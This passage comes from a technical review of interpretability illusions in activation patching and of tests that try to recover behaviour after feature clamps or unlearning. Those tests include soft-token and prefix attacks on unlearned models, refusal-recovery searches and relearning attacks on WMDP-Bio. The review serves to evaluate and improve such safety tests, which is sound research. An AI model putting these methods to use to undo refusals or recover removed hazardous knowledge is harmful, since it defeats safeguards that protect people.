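After Makelov's team replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, it could still find a direction in the MLP, and this one had an even stronger effect. This is perhaps the best evidence for the team's view, because it shows that a patch in that layer can succeed even if the layer hasn't learned anything about names.

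### Why using the null space need not be a fault

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose team developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that there is no reason to expect a network's natural states to avoid the null space of the next layer, because earlier weights determine how the states vary and the next layer responds to only some of that variation. An accurate description of what the network represents will therefore usually include something that does not affect the next layer.

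They illustrate this with the toy network. The third hidden value is the obvious carrier of the signal, but its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a null-space part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output. Removing this part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The null-space test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful.

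This counterexample depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector. Without rescaling, the same calculation for the inert-plus-dormant direction raises the output to 2.6, so the direction the test was meant to catch scores better. If we first rescale the vector to length 1, as Makelov's code does, both patches give exactly 5 and both directions pass. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. Either way, the test can't identify the direction it was meant to catch, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. The GPT-2 projection reads up to 768 directions, so the test can be informative there.

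Wu's team also points out that the toy network has more than one correct description, since $x - x + x$ copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer would make their illusory direction play the role of the faithful one, but respond that in a real model this rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

The two teams also interpret the GPT-2 numbers differently. Wu and colleagues think the patch found no relevant structure, because it flips only 4.2 per cent of answers. They add that a reduction in preference can mislead, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent. But the model in that example was almost undecided to begin with. GPT-2 Small typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent reduction would bring this down to about 6 to 1, which is a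 substantial change for one component even if it rarely flips the answer.

Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing on a second experiment, in which Makelov's team changed the city that a larger GPT-2 model named for a landmark. The team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source run's answer. Recovery searches that fit a separate vector to each input have the same weakness.

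Neither team denies that the patches change the output. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure", which is close to saying that the network has a route it isn't using.

### Harmless and pernicious departures from natural states

Ordinary inputs don't move activations along a dormant direction, so a patch along it puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common methods produce unnatural states: mean-difference patches, SAE reconstructions and a variant of DAS. They argue that many of these departures are harmless, because a change in the null space of all later computation has no effect on behaviour, and an unusual combination of values may still fall on the same side of every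 decision boundary.

A departure is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs in that context. In one example, a small network classifies states as A or B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both B states as A, but for one of them, only the third unit is active. The output doesn't show that the patch has bypassed the network's usual way of recognising A.

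Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a context input and a third possible answer, C, to the network. The patched state still gives A in some contexts, but in others it gives C where a natural state would not. A recovery that looks normal on one prompt could therefore behave differently when the surrounding text changes.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is good evidence that some internal change can produce answer A, but it is misleading as evidence that the network normally recognises A in this way. Grant and colleagues have no reliable method for identifying the harmful cases, but they can make departures smaller by adding a training term that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same intended values. In a Llama-based model, a small weight on this term brought the patched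 states closer to natural ones without reducing the patch's accuracy.

A recovery search could include a similar term penalising unnatural states, but this could favour reversal. A clamp may push the model into an unnatural state, and the nearest natural state may be the one the clamp replaced. Combined with an encoder constraint, the penalty could favour indirect reversal.

### Parasite features

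Makelov's construction requires an inert direction and a dormant one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, drop both requirements. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs by some property with a direction that steers the output, although the model does not connect the two. The model may normally use both directions for other purposes. Makelov's cases are a special kind of parasite feature.

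Ordinary DAS reads and writes along the same direction. A more general linear map lets the patch read along one vector $r$ and write along another, $q$, much as an SAE reads with its encoder and writes with its decoder:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + \bigl(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\bigr)\, q$$

Sutter's team proves that a suitable map exists if any two inputs from different classes differ enough along $r$ for the patch to push the state across the output boundary, and any two from the same class differ too little for the patch to change the output. The network then passes the test for an algorithm that links the two properties, whether or not the network links them in practice. The team also proves a version for ordinary DAS under stricter conditions.

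Sutter and colleagues trained a patch in the language model Pythia-1b that made the model use "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't compute one, but the patch had a strong effect on sentences that weren't used to train it.

Their second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column, and the hypothesis, taken from the MIB benchmark, was that a model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter's team found a patch at layer 20 that used the carry to move the answer up or down by ten. They then trained patches that used the same carry to shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, and each succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Since no sensible method of addition uses a carry to add three, shifting the answer by ten is weak evidence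 that the model uses a carry.

Removing the two-dimensional plane behind the carry patch lowered the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. Although the plane can control the answer, the model barely depends on it, unless other components made up for the loss.

The position of the natural states in the plane also helps distinguish the cases. With genuine verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, both classes lie in a neutral region, and the patch has to move them out of it. These results don't rule out a carry feature in some other form, such as a nonlinear one.

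### The whole state as a reference

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares every learned patch with whole-state patching at the same site, which transfers only what the network computed there. Learned patches often have a larger effect than whole-state patching, as Makelov's residual-stream direction did.

A short calculation explains how a part can exceed the whole. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. To first order, adding a vector $u$ changes the score by $w \cdot u$. A patch along a unit direction $d$ adds $(d \cdot \Delta)d$, so its effect is $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. Summing over any complete set of orthogonal unit directions gives

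$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

The right-hand side is the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than that exactly when the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number, meaning that together they push the output the opposite way.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the learned direction isolates a concept more cleanly. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway patch has a larger effect than the whole-state patch because it also changes the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction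 still has an effect of 0.5. This is Makelov's inert-plus-dormant direction, so the same geometry produces both the illusion and the excess effect.

When all input pairs share one output-reading direction, the largest first-order effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state's, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the reading direction and the average change in the state. Just before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best single direction would have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

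One study tested 90 tasks in 14 models. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input, and this effect was the reference. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded the reference in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect per model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. When DAS started from the same directions but was trained to match the reference, its effect ended a median of 3.0 per cent away. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective. Testing on new input pairs did not generally remove the excess, because an objective can favour a shift that works for every pair.

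In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, although most of these changes were small. In one film review, copying the whole layer-10 state at the verb "cherished" changed the model's verdict 9 per cent as much as changing the input did, while patching the learned direction changed it 86 per cent as much. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed nearly all of this difference. Across all the sites, it removed 58 per cent of DAS's excess over whole-state patching but left 90 per cent of the whole-state effect. Many learned patches seem to work by drawing later attention to the patched token.

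Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps when reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with its uncertainty. Other parts of the layer can mask this effect, so also test the site together with one other region of the sentence.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
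3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The check takes little compute because it needs at most five patched runs per input pair and no gradients.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't identify the route that produced it. In Makelov's toy network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. Conversely, the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state, but other evidence supports it. The measurements also cover only patches between two inputs, in models without chat training. For safety edits, Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the further concern that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the unedited network doesn't use, leaving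 the original route intact. If a search then restored the behaviour, it might only have cancelled the suppression, which would not be evidence about redundancy in the unedited model.

### Recovery at the clamped site

None of these studies tests recovery after a clamp, but their reasoning extends to it. A single-layer clamp moves the state only along the decoder directions of the clamped features, so copying the original state back changes it only within their span. We can therefore split any recovery perturbation into two orthogonal parts:

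$$\delta = \delta_{\text{in}} + \delta_{\text{out}}$$

The first part lies in the decoder span, and the second, $\delta_{\text{out}}$, is perpendicular to it. The original and clamped states don't differ along $\delta_{\text{out}}$, so if that part restores the answer, the search has added something that the network did not compute at that site on that input. When a clamp covers several layers, this holds only at the first, because the states at later layers also differ as a result of the computation in between.

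The encoder constraint usually means that a recovery must have a component outside the decoder span. Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions and those of $A$ the encoder directions. A perturbation entirely inside the decoder span has the form $Da$, and the constraint requires $A^\top D a = 0$. If $A^\top D$ is invertible, the only solution is $a = 0$, so every nonzero perturbation that satisfies the constraint has a component outside the decoder span.

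It can still undo much of the clamp. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the search added $(-2, 4)$ and the decoder direction was $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two parts are

$$\delta_{\text{in}} = (1.2,\, 1.6), \qquad \delta_{\text{out}} = (-3.2,\, 2.4)$$

The clamp lowered the second coordinate by 4. The first part restores 1.6 and the second restores 2.4, so 40 per cent of the recovery puts back what the clamp removed. The encoder's reading of the feature doesn't show this, because the two parts change it by +2 and −2, which cancel out.

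Replaying the two parts separately would show which one restores the answer. If $\delta_{\text{in}}$ does so by itself, the recovery is at least partly a reversal, even with zero drift. If only $\delta_{\text{out}}$ does, the recovery could still be an indirect reversal, a bypass or an injection.

A change that the network did not compute may still follow a direction that the network uses. In the capital-city example, the original state might contain a weak association between the Lakers and Sacramento, which the clamp leaves alone. A search could restore "Sacramento" by making this association three times as strong. Researchers could check how far ordinary inputs move the state along $\delta_{\text{out}}$, and whether the model's answers change as the state moves. If natural states reach the recovered value and the model gives the matching answer, the search has probably used a working part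 of the model. If natural states all stay near zero along this direction, the recovery looks more like one of Sutter's parasitic cases.

The search's objective also affects the graded recovery score, which is always 1 when the original state is restored. Rewarding an ever stronger preference for "Sacramento" encourages scores above 1, which can be avoided by making the unedited model's preference the target. The formula for the largest possible excess doesn't apply here because a recovery search can add any vector within its constraints, not just part of the difference between two natural states.

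### Available routes and used routes

A recovery through $\delta_{\text{out}}$ shows that a search can find a route, but not that the unedited model uses that route on that input or any other.

A defender of recovery tests can reply that the bottleneck claim is that no other route is available, so finding one refutes it even if the unedited network never uses that route. Anyone who relies on the clamp as a safeguard also has reason to care about unused routes, since something other than a search might activate them.

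This reply is correct, but the refutation is informative about the particular features only if the test limits what the search may add and rules out injection. Even then, the weaker claim that the unedited model normally produces the answer through these features could still be true. Challenging that claim requires evidence from the unedited model, such as patches between natural inputs.

For a safeguard, the most important question is whether ordinary text can activate the route. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs, as well as edits, can activate the hidden routes they found. Cui and colleagues' soft-suffix search on refusals offers a small clue. The search acted through the prompt, so the model had to compute every later state itself, and the drift was large. Perhaps routes with little drift are hard to reach from the input. But nothing in the search discouraged drift, so it may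 just have found the easiest solution. Repeating it with a penalty on drift, and then with real words in place of trained vectors, would help settle whether text can activate low-drift routes.

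## Could the attack have supplied the behaviour itself?

Whether ordinary text can activate a hidden route matters only if the model has such a route. A recovery search is given the target answer in advance, so it may write that answer into the model's state (injection) instead of finding it there.

Orthogonality constraints and drift measurements can't rule out that the attack supplied the behaviour, because both concern only the edited features. The direct test is a negative control that runs the same search, under the same constraints, for a behaviour the model never had. If that search succeeds just as easily, success on the original behaviour is no evidence that the model retained anything. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on unlearning, where this problem came up earlier.

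### How much a search can write into a model

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output a search can dictate by changing the internal state at a few token positions. The models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Control over one position was enough to fix up to about 100 output tokens exactly. The maximum number of tokens followed a simple rule:

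$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

Here $a$ is the number of positions the search controls, $f$ is the fraction of each state's dimensions it may change, and $n$ is the number of prompts on which the same perturbation must work. Each state has $d$ dimensions stored at $p$ bits each. The vocabulary size is $V$, and $\chi$ is the number of input bits needed to control one output bit, which Fort estimated at 16 to 25.

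For a 2,048-dimensional state, 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000, the rule gives 84 to 131 tokens per position. An encoder constraint on 20 features lowers $f$ from 1 to 0.99, which leaves the search with about one fewer token per position.

The rule also applies to perturbations shared by many questions. One fixed vector can produce different answers to different questions because its effect depends on the prompt, so $n$ prompts divide the capacity between them. A choice among four letters takes only 2 bits. On Fort's figures, one position could hold roughly 650 to 1,000 such choices, while the 91 valid flips in the exam experiment need at most 182 bits. A shared vector's success is therefore good evidence against injection only on questions the search didn't use.

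These capacities are upper limits. Fort's search acted before the first layer, so the whole network could decode the perturbation, and a tight limit on the perturbation's size would reduce how much of the output a search can control. Still, the upper limits are very high for a test that requires only a one-letter answer.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) separates what a trained vector supplies from what the model supplies. It trains an input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a given text, then subtracts the tokens the model would have predicted correctly anyway. The subtraction matters for books and fan fiction, where the model can guess some of the words, but makes almost no difference for random text, where nearly everything comes from the vector. A recovery test needs a similar subtraction to separate the attack's contribution from the model's.

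### Soft tokens that produce facts the model never learned

A soft token is a trained vector that takes the place of a word in a model's input. Earlier researchers used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned information from models, and took this as a sign that the unlearning had failed. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that inference with a negative control in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

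They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For each question, they appended soft tokens to the prompt and trained them to make the model produce the benchmark's answer. If the training failed, they doubled the number of tokens, up to 16. The table gives the average number needed.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
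| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The first row suggests that the number of soft tokens needed hardly depends on whether a model has learned the answers. Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so it can't have learned about these authors, yet it needed about three soft tokens, almost as few as the model trained on the answers. (The evidence is less clear for Llama 3, which came out after the benchmark.) The last two rows therefore don't show that the unlearning failed, even though the attack extracted answers from the unlearned models about as easily as from the trained ones.

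Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models, but their test was not very sensitive. The number of tokens varied widely between questions, with standard deviations above 3. The smallest p-value was 0.509, for a difference of 0.45 tokens. This implies a standard error of about 0.7, so the test could have missed a real difference of a whole token. Longer training would have made such a difference even harder to detect, because with 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, every answer came out with one or two soft tokens.

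In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked for strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token forced 150 characters, and ten forced over 400. With 94 possible characters, a string of 150 contains about 980 bits, as much as the answers to 490 four-option questions. Some training runs failed and had to be restarted from another random seed, at most ten times per string. Since computing time limited the experiment to ten soft tokens, 400 characters is not an upper bound.

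The soft tokens might show where an answer came from. Chen's team trained a classifier to tell soft tokens fitted to the untaught model from those fitted to the TOFU-trained one. The classifier could separate the two groups in its training data, but it could not decisively classify soft tokens from the unlearned models.

A residual-stream search acts later in the network than this one, and Cui and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation. But both searches fit a separate vector to each prompt and aim at a known answer, and these features make injection easy.

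### How many bits a prompt can carry

Ordinary text can also inject information, although it gives a search much less freedom than soft tokens do. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues on models that had unlearned WMDP-Bio, the biology exam from the clamp experiments. The attack put an optimised prefix of 100 text tokens before every question, which raised accuracy to nearly 55 per cent.

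Feng's team compared two quantities. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, the prefix can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The exam has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so storing 55 per cent of the answers takes about

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The prefix could in principle contain all the answers it appeared to recover.

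The two numbers match partly by coincidence. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, and reaching 55 per cent accuracy on four equally likely options takes at least $2 - H(0.55) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29$ bits per question, where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The whole exam therefore takes about 370 bits, which strengthens Feng's argument. But a model can't decode every bit of a prompt. In one small model, Fort needed about eight prompt tokens to control a single output token. At that rate, 100 tokens would carry only about 200 usable bits.

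A more basic difficulty is that Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, so the search never saw most of the answers. A prefix can't contain answers that its search had no access to, whatever its capacity. The loss also rewarded internal states close to the original model's, which gave the search some information from that model, but only on those few questions. The estimate shows that capacity doesn't rule out injection, but not that injection took place.

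To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama 3.2 model on the exam until it had memorised the answers, then optimised a prefix on this copy using seven questions. With this prefix, the unmodified model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. Nobody had removed anything from this model, so the improvement can't mean that an unlearning method had failed.

Feng and colleagues interpret the gain as injected knowledge. The prefix may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, for instance by making it answer in the expected format. This is hard to rule out because the model's accuracy was well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing even without the prefix. A useful control would be to make the copy memorise wrong answers and optimise a prefix on it. If that prefix also raised the unmodified model's accuracy, the answers memorised by the copy would explain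 little of the gain.

Retraining can raise accuracy in a similar way. Feng's team fine-tuned Phi-1.5, another model older than TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions outside the training set, although facts about one invented person shouldn't help it answer questions about another. The team attributes this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. Each author has ten questions, so such a test should also keep all of an author's questions together, in either the training set or the test set.

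Feng's team proposes two principles. **Minimal information injection** means that an evaluation should add as little information as possible to the model it tests, and the team recommends that evaluators disclose an "injection budget". **Downstream task awareness** means that an evaluation should cover the various ways people will use the model. The second principle comes from a discrepancy between two kinds of test. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when it answered multiple-choice questions by letter but only 26.3 per cent when the team judged the text it wrote. If the knowledge had returned, it should have helped with both.

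### Testing on facts that the search never saw

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a design that largely avoids the problem for edits to the weights. They take a set of independent facts that an unlearning method was supposed to remove, split it at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, retrain the unlearned model on $T$, and test it on $V$. Retraining on $T$ can undo a general tendency to withhold the facts, but it can't teach the answers in $V$, because $T$ doesn't contain them.

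The design follows from a definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

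The condition is that the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if history had gone differently and the answer were 1949. High accuracy on $V$ after retraining on $T$ shows that this condition fails.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. For facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining returned accuracy on $V$ to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, so most of the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

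One of their datasets consists of random birth years for random names, which they had to teach the model. As a negative control, they took a model that had never learned any of these birth years and retrained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, and picking the best result from several learning rates and training lengths will usually give a little more, so the retraining itself supplied little or nothing.

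No such control exists for the historical dates, because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without any text about the twentieth century. For those dates we have to assume that the facts are independent, and Feng's result on TOFU shows that this assumption can fail.

Another experiment serves as a positive control. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the information had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the birthdays was 35 per cent after unlearning and returned to 83 per cent after retraining on $T$, which shows that the method can detect hidden facts.

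A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret. Two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35 per cent on the birthdays, which is not much better than guessing. But a method might hide each fact in a separate place, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't recover the others.

### Retraining on data that contain no answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) impose a looser condition, allowing retraining data that is related to the forgotten material but does not directly answer any test question. They use this condition to distinguish "relearning" from simply "learning" the information again, and call the procedure benign relearning.

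In one test, researchers made a model unlearn ten of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, then retrained it on text that never mentioned certain book titles. The model produced those titles in more than 70 per cent of cases after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning. An invented title is almost impossible to guess, so this is good evidence that the model had retained it. On questions from the WMDP benchmark, retraining on general public information raised one unlearned model's average answer score from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale. This is weaker evidence, because a capable model might infer some answers from related material. Applying the same retraining to a model that had never learned the answers would show how many can be inferred this way.

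An experiment with lists of common names shows how much the choice of data matters. The model had memorised that "Mark" follows "Anthony" and then unlearned it.

| Retraining text | "Anthony Mark" recovered |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

None of these texts contained "Mark". The gibberish row is a baseline for how much recovery any disturbance of the weights might produce. Recovery also depended on the strength of the original association. After the longest retraining, the pair always came back if it had occurred seven times in the training sequence, but never if it had occurred only once.

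Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better with related data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later found that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. An earlier benchmark had favoured related topics partly because its larger datasets gave the model more training steps. With equal steps, most of that advantage disappeared, and in one case meaningless filler text worked about as well as text on the topic.

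Yoon's team also made a model forget the full names of TOFU authors and compared two retraining sets for recovering them. One set contained other questions about the same authors, and its text included their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. Retraining on the second set consistently recovered more of the forgotten names, even though that set didn't include them. Injection can't easily explain this result.

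The result also makes failed recoveries less informative. Yoon and colleagues could suppress relearning by paraphrasing the material in varied ways before unlearning it, and a test with badly chosen retraining data might miss knowledge that other data would reveal.

### Measuring the difference between eliciting and teaching

Feng's estimate counts how much information an attack could carry. Since then, researchers have developed a measure of how much useful information training actually adds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it for a model that trains on $n$ examples in sequence:

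$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits needed to encode the answers as the model improves. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode $n$ new examples with the final model, $\theta^*$. The difference is the predictive information the model learned.

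Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, at 2 bits per question, and ends at 0.2 bits. If it makes the whole improvement after five examples, the excess description length is $5 \times 1.8 = 9$ bits. If it takes 500 examples, the excess is 900 bits. The final accuracy may be the same, but in the first case the model probably had the ability already, and in the second it probably had to learn it. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

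In a recovery test, Donoway and colleagues' measure is informative only for a perturbation that many questions share. Random labels give a value near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples. A search that injected one arbitrary answer per question would therefore also score near zero, the same as a very efficient elicitation. Only the elicitation would improve accuracy on questions that weren't used in training.

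Counting adjustable numbers is less helpful. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95 per cent of it. A recovery vector at one position has about 2,000 adjustable numbers, which is plenty for elicitation and, by Fort's rule, for injection too.

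The most direct comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds such a model by training one model on two sets of invented facts, then training a second in the same way but without the set to be forgotten. The second model is as competent as the first on the retained facts. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also argues for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one, including their internal representations, because a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten something while recoverable traces remain.

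Such twins are not perfect. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cautions that the retained data may contain information correlated with the forgotten data, and that one retrained model reflects only one training recipe. Using invented facts reduces the first problem, and several training runs would reduce the second.

### A wrong-answer control for clamps

The June 2026 study by Cui and colleagues has no comparable control. Its losses reward the probe's own class, the correct letter, the correct name and, for refusals, the unedited model's response. It reports no run that targets a wrong answer or a fact the model never learned.

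The exam experiment would be a good place to add a control. In each of the 91 valid flips, the clamped model chooses a wrong letter, which leaves the correct letter and two other wrong ones. Researchers could run the search towards each of these three, keeping the clamp, token positions, projection, number of steps and size limit the same. They should leave out the letter the clamped model already chooses, since the search would succeed there without changing anything. The original experiment took less than two GPU-hours, so the additional runs would take little compute.

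It would be better to repeat the runs at several size limits than to use only one, and to record the smallest limit at which each target succeeds. With a single generous limit, all three targets might succeed every time, which would hide any difference between them. The limits would ideally include some between 2 and 10, where the small budget test went from no recoveries to full recovery.

A second control would use questions about invented organisms, with one option marked as correct at random. On a real question, the model may be harder to push towards a wrong answer because it has learned the right one. An invented question removes that obstacle. These cases can't be valid flips, because the unedited model has learned no answer to them, so researchers would select answer orders in which the clamped model chooses an unmarked option. They would also have to check that the clamp is active,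 since it operates only when its biology features respond.

| Result for wrong and invented answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| They succeed as often as correct answers, at the same size limits | The recovery rate is no evidence of retained knowledge, although the model may have retained it |
| They succeed, but need larger perturbations | The model probably helps with the correct answer, and a large enough search can do without that help |
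| They fail at limits where correct answers succeed | Injection alone is an unlikely explanation at those limits |
| Only the wrong answers are harder | The clamped model may still know enough to resist them, or they may be implausible on their face |

Even the third result would show only that the search relied on something in the model. That could be the original route after an indirect reversal, so the result would not establish a bypass. The correct letter might also start with an advantage, if the clamp had pushed it only slightly below the letter now ranked first. Researchers should therefore record how far each target trails that letter before the search begins, and compare targets with similar gaps. They should also calculate uncertainty over questions rather than flips.

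The held-out design also applies to clamps. Researchers could train one shared perturbation on some of the exam questions and test it on the others, keeping every answer order of a question on the same side of the split. If the correct answers returned on unseen questions, the perturbation could not have contained them, provided the benchmark had no shortcuts of the kind Feng's team found in TOFU. To check for shortcuts, researchers could train a second perturbation on the same questions with shuffled answers. If it worked equally well on unseen questions, the correct answers in the training set would not be responsible for the recovery. The perturbation might instead be cancelling the disruption the clamp causes.

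Cui's exam test scores only letters. Based on Feng's second principle, researchers could also remove the options and check whether the recovered model gives a higher probability to the text of the correct answer. A vector that only promotes the letter C would not raise that probability.

For name completion, the equivalent control is to aim for a third name that doesn't occur in the sentence. Refusals need a different control because the search aims at a whole response. Researchers could replace the target with the unedited model's answer to an unrelated, harmless prompt of similar length. If the search reproduced that answer as closely as it reproduced the original responses, the resemblance counts would be no evidence that the model had kept its own response. The attack seems less likely to have supplied the responses to these prompts than the exam answers, because only 34 of the 66 recovered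 responses resembled the original even though the loss rewarded resemblance. Ending a refusal is much easier than supplying a whole response, since changing the first few words can be enough.

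## Recovery that happens without any search

Injection can't explain a recovery that happens without a search. When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts sometimes change in ways that restore some of the lost effect, even though the experiment doesn't optimise for recovery. This is called self-repair, and it gives observational evidence about which alternative routes become active without an optimiser.

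### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case comes from the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found three attention heads, the "name movers", that copy the right name to the output. They replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over similar sentences about unrelated people, which removes information about which name is right. To their surprise, the score difference between the two names fell by only 5 per cent.

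Wang's team identified eight backup heads that had taken over. Four already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the others attended to both names or followed the wrong one. Even with these heads included, the proposed circuit was incomplete. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's score difference diverge from the full model's by up to 3.09 points, compared with the model's normal score difference of 3.56.

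Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and could teach it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

McGrath's team used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. For each layer, they compared the total loss in the answer's score with the layer's direct effect, the part of its output that reaches the score without passing through other components. If later layers didn't react, the two would match. For the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more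 than before, which the team compared to the Hydra growing new heads. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

### Smaller edits on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath's removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define

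$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the logit is the model's raw score for the correct next token and DE is the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Across several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose above its original value. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

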